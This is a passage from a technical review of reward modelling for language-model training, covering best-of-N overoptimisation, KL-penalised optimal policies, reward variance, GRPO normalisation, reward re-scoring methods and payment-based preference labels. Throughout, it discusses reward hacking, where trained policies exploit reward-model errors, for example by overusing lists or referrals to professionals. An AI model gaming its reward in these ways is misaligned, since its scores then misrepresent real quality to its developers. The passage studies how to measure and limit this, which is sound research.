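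Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the labeller and N up to 8,192. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth was clearly much slower than √M. Based on their theory, they recommend a KL divergence that grows like log M, which for best-of-N means N can grow roughly in proportion to M.

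On tasks with checkable answers, the size of the decline varies widely. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used an open reward model from 2023 to pick the best. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. By contrast, Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on GSM8K and a harder mathematics set with N up to 256, and found no statistically clear decline when the models' input included both question and answer.

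Gui and colleagues also examined 13 public reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. With one of these six reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by N = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by as much as 17.1 points. Serious failures at moderate N therefore seem uncommon but concentrated, though we can't tell from 32 responses what would happen at N = 1,000.

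### Which errors cause a decline

If a learned score is the true reward plus an independent error, a very high score can come from an excellent response or from a large error. Whether drawing more samples helps depends on how common huge errors are. Gui and colleagues prove that with Gaussian errors, large errors are so rare that more samples always help. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, the highest scores eventually become unrelated to quality as samples are added, and the average true reward of the chosen response falls back to that of a random sample.

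It can sink further if the reward model makes larger errors on bad responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, so pairwise order decides the first step. For large N, only the extremes matter. Suppose both kinds of score are Gaussian, and correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger standard deviation. The incorrect answers catch up at around

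N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1, this number is about 7 when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. Yano and colleagues used several recent reward models to score 10,000 responses to each problem in an existing dataset. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

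### Choosing N and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller N. Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the best N from a sample of responses whose true reward is known. They state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, which would make the search easy. The theorem is too strong, as a counterexample shows. Suppose true reward averages 0 for responses with scores in the bottom half, 0.5 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.1 from the 90th to the 99th, and 0.6 above that. The average for best-of-N then rises to 0.35 at N = 4, falls to 0.24 at N = 22 and climbs again to 0.42 at N = 100. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, that the average true reward for best-of-N can't change direction more often than the curve Q does.

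Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. This method needs known correct answers for some prompts, but an alternative from Yano and colleagues doesn't. It fits two Gaussians to the scores, assumes that the higher one represents correct answers, and stops sampling when the formula above predicts a decline in accuracy. Yano and colleagues report that this helped where accuracy would otherwise have declined. But it relies on the shape of the score distribution, which a monotone transformation can change arbitrarily without changing which responses are picked. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the spread of the top scores didn't help predict where a limit would raise accuracy.

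Sriraman and Block's remedy is to choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of samples, which uses only the order of the scores. In the example with 100 responses, a random choice from the top ten returns the worst response 10% of the time and otherwise one of the nine best. The average quality is 86.5, higher than best-of-N's peak of 82.9. Drawing more samples no longer magnifies the reward model's errors, although the developer still has to choose the fraction.

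Yu and colleagues' remedy does depend on the size of the scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Large prediction errors suggest that a response is unusual, so they subtract a penalty from its score. To combine the reward and the penalty, they had to put both on a common scale and choose a weight. With the same weight, a monotone transformation of the reward could change which response is selected. The combined score kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, its accuracy was only 11.0%, while selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1%.

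## Using the scores in reinforcement learning

Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the policy is to generate each response, and the size of each change depends on the gaps between scores. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore produce different policies.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models, including two variants of BT. They did about equally well at picking the best of several responses, as judged by a larger reward model. But when PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, trained a small Llama model on their scores, two of the three policies quickly deteriorated through reward hacking. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps between scores, because PPO can also move a policy further from its starting point than picking the best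 response does, which exposes it to more of the reward model's mistakes.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. For a single prompt, the policy that does this best is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

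r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum.

The formula multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes only Z, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Changing the ratios between gaps gives a different policy.

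Suppose a policy writes A, B and C equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A monotone transformation re-scores them as 0, 1.9 and 2.

| Scores used | β | A | B | C | KL | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.16 | 11% | 26% | 62% | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 1 | 7% | 44% | 49% | 0.21 | 1.42 |

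The last two rows have the same KL divergence, but optimising the re-scored reward raises the true reward by 0.42 points instead of 0.51. In that case, much of the divergence comes from making B more likely, although B is only an average response.

A correct order is enough if the penalty is small. To make C twenty times as likely as B, a developer needs a β of about 1/3 with the true rewards and 1/30 with the re-scored ones. With no penalty, the best policy always writes C under either reward. Sun and colleagues have this contextual bandit setting in mind. Developers rarely train a language model that far, because the reward model is imperfect and they don't want the language model to give one answer every time.

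### Why only an affine re-scoring loses nothing

Optimising a re-scored reward cannot yield more true reward than optimising the true reward at the same KL divergence. The optimal policy for the true reward at some β has the same penalty as any other policy with the same divergence. If the other policy achieved at least as much true reward, it would do at least as well on the objective, which is impossible because the optimum is unique.

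A re-scored reward r′ therefore loses nothing only if it leads to the same policy. This requires

r′(y)/β′ = r(y)/β + constant

for every response the policy can write, so r′ must be an affine transformation of r.

For small divergences, expanding the formula for π* shows how much a distortion costs:

gain in true reward ≈ ρ · s · √(2 · KL)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward among the starting policy's responses to the prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the true and the learned reward among the same responses. An affine transformation keeps ρ at 1. In the example ρ is 0.89, so the re-scoring reduces the gain by 11% for small moves. At a divergence of 0.21, the reduction is 17%.

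Many distortions do less harm. Cubing rewards of 1, 2 and 4, as in the earlier example, still leaves ρ at 0.97 if the three responses are equally likely. The gaps between scores matter in reinforcement learning, but they don't have to be very accurate.

The proof also assumes that the developer wants the highest average true reward, that the learned reward has no errors apart from the re-scoring, and that training reaches the optimum. Deliberate re-scoring can help when one of these assumptions fails.

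### How closely training follows the formula

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the third assumption with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They edited a reward model to give more or less credit for features such as headers and bullet points, then continued training from six partly trained policies in a total of 54 runs.

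Their forecast uses the covariance between a feature and the change in reward among responses to the same prompt. If editing the reward model raises the reward more for responses with more headers, the policy should learn to write more headers, in proportion to that covariance. The forecast needs only samples from the policy and scores from the old and new reward models. For 20 changes, it predicted the same direction at every starting point, and that direction was correct each time. It also explained 82% of the variation in the policies' response after 200 steps. Covariance depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a monotone transformation of the scores can change the forecast without changing any ranking.

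The same rule holds early in training and at the optimum, but with different multipliers. At the optimum the multiplier is 1/β. Early in training it is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, and Wang and colleagues found that β made no difference at that stage. Later, the response levelled off at about half of what the optimum implies. In the experiment that measured this, training behaved as if β were 0.003 to 0.007 higher than its set value, which was normally 0.005.

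The forecast of true quality held for fewer steps. Over the first 30 steps, it ranked the edits almost correctly by how much they widened the gap between the learned reward and the scores from stronger reward models (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the actual ranking of the controlled edits had reversed, though three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

### Policy gradients and reward variance

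Since training rarely reaches the optimum, its speed matters as well. The simplest policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. A policy gradient step changes the logit of response y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

In the example with three equally likely responses, the true rewards change the logits of A, B and C by −0.33, 0 and +0.33. The re-scored rewards change them by −0.43, +0.20 and +0.23. B's probability now rises almost as fast as C's, although the true rewards would at first leave it unchanged.

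If all the scores are close to the average, each response changes the policy only slightly. The reward variance measures how spread out the scores are. It is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for the prompt, or equivalently half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses.

Razin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that low reward variance makes training slow. Let V be the variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount is at least

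constant · V^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. This holds for any model that writes text token by token, with or without a KL penalty, and for the true reward as well as the learned one. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the variance is low. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly, because its own derivatives are small too.

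A perfect ranking doesn't prevent low reward variance. Suppose a policy writes A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million times. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.001 and 1 ranks them correctly, but the reward variance is only about 0.00000125. The large gap between B and C adds only about 0.000001 to the variance, because the policy almost never writes C.

The theorem describes how training time scales, but its constant is too small to predict actual times. For responses of up to 512 tokens and a reward increase of 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the constant is at most 5 × 10^−8 divided by the square of a measure of how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The theorem also gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

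### A perfect ranking can train a policy more slowly

Theorem 2 compares two reward models for a policy with one logit per response. The first ranks every pair correctly, but gives the likely responses such similar scores that the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly. The second scores one good response far above the rest, but ranks every pair of the others wrongly. With 100 responses, its pairwise accuracy is at most 2%. Yet training on it raises the true reward quickly, in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response.

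A more general version of the result shows that, at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how quickly a policy will train.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the open language model Pythia-2.8B using RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline comes from the other samples for the same prompt. An existing reward model supplied the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from Pythia ("on-policy" pairs) instead of the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half the prompts, which keeps the order of responses to each prompt.

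| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could lower their true reward.

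Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on Pythia's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, since a policy improves only if training on the reward model's scores changes it enough and in the right direction.

Accurate reward models did, however, reach a given level of true reward with less KL divergence, as we would expect from the formula for the optimal policy. Developers limited by training time may therefore prefer different reward models from developers limited by divergence.

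### What the variance result leaves open

One reward model can easily change a correlation based on only six, and the sixth was built to be extreme. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, changing the starting policy, the true reward or the way they normalised the scores. The correlation between variance and true improvement fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. The combined measure's correlation with true improvement was higher in three of the repeats, at 0.73 to 0.89, but only 0.29 in the fourth, where the reward models had similar variances.

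The sixth reward model multiplies every score by 0.001 on half the prompts, which removes almost all the training signal there. Within each prompt this is an affine transformation, so the ratios between score gaps stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that a correct order within prompts isn't enough, but it doesn't measure the damage from stretching gaps unevenly.

Scaling up all the scores would raise the variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this didn't change the pattern. They suggest this is because scaling also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. Another likely reason is that their optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of a uniform change of scale. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, citing the variance theorem, and reports faster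 training. The theorem doesn't explain this gain, because it assumes exact gradients, in which noise unrelated to the response averages out.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all six. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for all six, but another reward model always produced a larger rise in true reward. The highest-variance model correctly ranked 64% to 68% of pairs of responses generated by the policies, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three.

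### Some wrong rankings speed up training

In a follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that a reward that ranks responses wrongly can be better for training than the true reward. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.08. A policy gradient step weights each response by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.08 ≈ 0.011 for the excellent one.

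The policy soon gives nearly all its probability to the mediocre response, so the average reward approaches 0.8 and the reward variance falls towards zero. The gradient favouring the excellent response is then only 0.2 times that response's tiny probability. If the reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, only the excellent response scores above the average, and its probability rises from the start.

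Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start, although the relative difference grows slowly. If p is the starting probability of the excellent response, the time is at least of order p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most of order p^(−1) with the wrong score. When p is one in a million, these two terms differ by a factor of 2.9, ignoring constant factors.

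The faster reward in this theorem starts with the lower variance, so initial reward variance is an incomplete guide to speed; the variance can collapse later. The theorem also assumes that learning to write one response doesn't affect the others. If the mediocre and excellent responses share features, learning to write the mediocre one may help the policy reach the excellent one.

The same choice arises when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied. The other gave one point for satisfying both and zero otherwise. When one constraint was initially much easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both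 rewards tended to work well. But all-or-nothing rewards fail if the model almost never satisfies both constraints, because it then has almost no successes to learn from.

### What group normalisation removes

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

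This removes any affine transformation within the group. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same advantages as scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130. GRPO would therefore undo the shrinking by which Razin and colleagues made their low-variance reward model. It doesn't remove other monotone transformations:

| Scores | Worst | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
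| 0, 1, 2, 10 | −0.82 | −0.57 | −0.32 | +1.70 |

The order is the same in both rows, but training encourages the second-best response in the first row and discourages it in the second. That is a mistake unless the best response really is so much better. If the score of 10 comes from an error in the reward model, that error makes training discourage a good response it would otherwise have encouraged.

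In groups of two, however, only the order of the scores matters, because the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. In larger groups, the ratios between the score gaps also matter.

Normalisation also hides how widely a group's scores are spread. Four responses with scores of 5.000, 5.001, 5.002 and 5.003 get the same advantages as the first row of the table. This protects training from low reward variance, but when the responses to a prompt are equally good, noise in the reward model produces advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. If the scores are exactly equal, the group provides no signal.

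The choice of reward model can still matter with GRPO. When Razin and colleagues repeated their test of four public reward models with GRPO, the true reward of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose by 0.07 to 0.13, depending on the reward model. For a Llama model of the same size, it rose by 0.27 to 0.29, and the differences between reward models were within the variation between runs.

### Re-scoring to limit reward hacking

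Some developers change the gaps on purpose. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ask which monotone transformation of BT scores is best for training. Their answer is

log σ(r(y) − r(reference))

where the reference is a response that is already good enough. If β = 1, inserting the re-scored reward into the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the BT probability that people prefer it to the reference. The policy then behaves like the starting policy restricted to responses that beat the reference.

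Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their BT scores differ by 2.3 points, so with β = 1, optimising the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. Optimising the re-scored reward multiplies it by only 1.01. Few readers would notice the difference between two such responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

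Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability σ(r(y) − r(reference)) itself, without the logarithm. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The two re-scorings treat bad responses very differently. The table shows how much a response gains when its BT score rises by 2 points:

| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
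|---|---|---|---|
| From −6 to −4 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| From 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid keeps almost the full incentive to improve bad responses and removes it for very good ones, while the sigmoid removes it for both very bad and very good ones.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at many strengths of the KL penalty. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt as the reference. At every level of KL divergence, the log-sigmoid reward led to higher win rates than the raw score. The policies trained with it also relied less on writing lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward model scored too highly.

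Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because a constant for each prompt only changes the normalising constant Z. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw score. Bradley-Terry leaves the zero point of each prompt arbitrary, so a log-sigmoid centred at zero flattens the differences between good responses on one prompt and between terrible responses on another.

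These gains are consistent with the proof that no re-scoring beats the true reward, because the raw scores came from a small, imperfect reward model and the test measured win rates instead of average true reward.

Fu and colleagues compared several ways of re-scoring by using each to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one epoch. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests in which another language model judges the responses.

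| Re-scoring | Affine at any given moment? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.1% |
| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | Yes | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | No | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | No | 47.6% |
| Rescale to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | Yes | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | No | 70.8% |

The policy trained on the raw score collapsed, losing 999 of 1,000 comparisons with its own starting point, so the raw score is a weak baseline here. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 prevented the collapse without changing the ratio of any two gaps between scores. Rescaling mainly makes the scores smaller, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw score. Most of the benefit in this table may therefore come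 from smaller rewards, with the sigmoid's curve adding the last 4 points.

The shape did matter in another test. Fu and colleagues moved a steeper sigmoid three points to the right, which kept the order of the responses but made the curve almost flat at the scores where training begins. The policy improved more slowly at first and later drifted into reward hacking.

PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that becomes unstable when rewards are very large. GRPO has no critic. It also normalises rewards within each group, so changing their scale can't help in the same way.

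### Turning scores into ranks

PAR can average its reward over several reference responses. If it gave 1 for each reference that a response outscores and 0 for each of the others, instead of using a smooth curve, the average would be the share of references outscored. With many references from the starting policy, this share approaches the response's quantile under that policy. A response at the 90th percentile would get a reward of about 0.9, whatever its raw score.

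Quantiles stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, even one that differs between prompts. Training on quantiles therefore depends only on the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (2024) and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO, 2025) both replace scores with quantiles.

Quantiles also make Z easy to compute. If the starting policy can write a great many different responses, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

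Z = ∫ e^(u/β) du = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

with u running from 0 to 1. This is the same for every prompt and every reward model. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the very best responses about 10 times as likely as before, and its average response scores higher than 90% of the starting policy's. The KL divergence is 1.3.

This policy has the highest win rate against the starting policy possible at its KL divergence, because a response's quantile is its chance of beating a random response from the starting policy. *InfAlign* derives the quantile as the right reward when the developer wants a high win rate and will use the trained policy as it is. If the developer will apply a procedure such as best-of-N to the trained policy, the right transformation of the reward score is generally different.

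A developer who uses ranks replaces the reward model's scale with another one. On the quantile scale, going from the 50th to the 60th percentile is worth as much as going from the 90th to the 100th. This happens to be correct in the example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, because the three equally likely responses are evenly spaced on both scales. Ranks would therefore correct a reward model that scored them 0, 1.9 and 2. But if 0, 1.9 and 2 were the true rewards, ranks would distort them. At a KL divergence of 0.21, the policy trained on ranks would earn 1.75 points on average, compared with 1.82 for the one trained on the true rewards.

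A developer can also apply another increasing function to the quantile, such as squaring it. An appendix of *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* discusses the equivalence of all such bounded functions. They lead to different policies at a fixed β, but when β is small, the policy depends mostly on the function's slope near the top, and changing β can compensate for a different slope. Squaring doubles the slope at the top, so it has about the same effect as halving β. On average, a response from a policy trained on squared quantiles with β = 0.1 beats 94% of the starting policy's responses, compared with 95% for plain quantiles with β = 0.05.

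The same choice arises within a GRPO group. Replacing the scores of four responses with ranks makes the advantages independent of the gaps, but the developer still has to decide how much each rank is worth:

| Values for worst to best | Worst | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

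All three rules use only the order of the scores. The first mildly encourages the second-best response, the second encourages it as much as the best one, and the third discourages it as much as the worst. Using ranks limits the damage from a single score that is far too high, because that response counts only as the best of four. But ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores, so four nearly identical answers produce as strong a training signal as one excellent answer and three bad ones.

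## Trading off gains across prompts and goals

Reinforcement learning trains one set of weights to increase the average reward over many prompts. An update that makes answers shorter may improve replies to factual questions but remove a necessary warning from replies to medical ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each change matters, so the reward model has to measure both on one scale, which rankings of responses to the same prompt don't provide.

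Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, looked for such trades by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell as usual, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Not all of these increases mean the policy got worse, because some labels are wrong, and an improving policy should fit a wrong label less well.

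Even a network that could treat every prompt separately would face a version of this problem. If the developer allows a fixed total KL divergence, the more the policy diverges from the reference model on one prompt, the less it can diverge on the others. The gaps between scores determine how the optimal policy divides this total, with the most divergence on prompts where the gaps are largest.

### An impossibility proof with two prompts

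Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from labels that record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. This holds even if the labels are error-free and unlimited in number.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their labels are identical. Given these labels, any algorithm chooses the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

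In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, a gain worth 100, while the other makes two improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two prompts to one, although the first model is far more valuable.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an algorithm will choose badly. If one model is better on every prompt, rankings are enough to identify it.

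A correct ranking across prompts, which Sun and colleagues also ask for, still doesn't determine how to trade a gain on one prompt against a gain on another. Suppose an update can raise the true reward from 0 to 2 on one prompt or from 4 to 5 on another. The first gain is larger. Cubing all the rewards keeps the complete ranking of responses, but the gains become 8 and 61, so the second is now larger. Even perfect cross-prompt labels therefore can't determine which gain is truly larger if they record only the order.

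### Which re-scorings keep the ranking of policies

Whitfill and Slocum also work out exactly what the developer needs to know. They assume that the developer's preferences between models are complete, transitive and continuous, and that mixing two models with the same third model never reverses a preference. The developer then ranks policies by a sum

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

over all prompts x and responses y, for some reward r. (This reward also reflects how important and how common each prompt is.) Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if

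r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt, and b(x) is a constant that may differ between prompts.

To prove this, suppose the rankings agree. A policy's value under r₁ is then an increasing function of its value under r₂. An equal mixture of two policies has a value halfway between theirs under either reward, so the function must map midpoints to midpoints. It is therefore a straight line, with slope a. This means every policy has the same value under the difference r₁ − a · r₂, which is possible only if that difference is the same for all responses to a given prompt.

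BT leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which is harmless here because a policy can't choose which prompts people send. But a multiplier that varies between prompts is harmful, and GRPO applies one when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Even if the reward model had measured each prompt's importance correctly, this division would remove that information. Replacing scores with quantiles within each prompt has the same effect.

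For tasks with several steps, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a more general result. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by a positive multiplier and two other kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds

γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for a step, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on future rewards. These additions cancel along the way, apart from a term that depends on the starting state. The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. If a task consists of one response to one prompt, shaping reduces to a constant for each prompt and the second change disappears. This leaves Whitfill and Slocum's formula.

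Any other re-scoring creates a conflict between the two rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards avoid this only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the set is limited to nearly optimal policies. If the set is finite, less similar pairs of rewards can also avoid conflict. They acknowledge that the definition is strict, because training may never make the harmful change.

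### Whether choice frequencies show what matters

A defender of BT can reply that real labels contain errors, which carry information about the strength of preferences. If people prefer one medical answer to another 99% of the time and one phrasing to another 60% of the time, BT fits reward gaps of 4.6 and 0.4, so the medical improvement counts about eleven times as much.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in theory, the size of reward differences can be inferred from BT-style errors, given unlimited comparisons. They stress that the result depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

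Whitfill and Slocum's counter-example uses two mistakes that almost everyone notices, an obvious spelling error in one response and dangerous medical advice in another. Both responses lose nearly every comparison with a corrected version, so BT treats the corrections as about equally important. Choice frequency shows how reliably people see a difference, and people can see even trivial differences very reliably. Suppose people reject the spelling error 99% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. If the medical error matters 500 times as much, its gap should be about 2,300. The chance that an annotator prefers the dangerous answer would have to be about one in 10^998, which no dataset could distinguish from zero.

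Whitfill and Slocum also object that datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody can observe the frequencies. But a network can pool similar pairs, as in the earlier example with key facts. The spelling example is the stronger objection because it holds even with unlimited data.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Money has a natural scale, on which a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements, whereas five points on a rating scale need not mean five times as much as one. The developer can then train the reward model with the regression described earlier, using these amounts instead of differences between ratings. With enough accurate amounts, this method leads to the developer's preferred model.

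Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They said naming a price took about 6–10% longer than only choosing. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's payments by that person's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. One high payment, 6.34 on this scale, was for a proper answer to a question about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. One low payment, 0.13, was for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

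The first test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge the models as a whole. Annotators compared the responses, named their payments and then said which model they preferred. Across 401 cases, a version of DPO trained on payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the payment version was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (Both count as right if the annotator was indifferent.)

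If each model gives a fixed answer to each prompt, ordinary DPO in this test picks the model that wins more of the three prompts, and the payment version picks the one with the larger total payment. The result shows that people's stated payments fit their overall judgements better than a count of wins does. It can't show whether the payments accurately reflect what matters, because the same people supplied both the payments and the judgements. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

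A second test used simulated labels from an existing reward model. One version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on the exact gaps in reward, and another only on which response won. Training on the gaps led to a 50% higher average reward, and the advantage was greatest on pairs with large gaps. This result shows what payments could achieve if people stated them perfectly.

The third test trained the same model on the human data:

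| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments helped where more was at stake and hurt on matters of style, which fits the theory. But the evidence from real training is much weaker than the theorem. Both models ranked unseen pairs barely better than chance, as the first row shows, and both lost more than 94% of their comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4. The results also depend strongly on β. At β = 0.01 the payment version ranked 65% of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both ranked only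 34% correctly.

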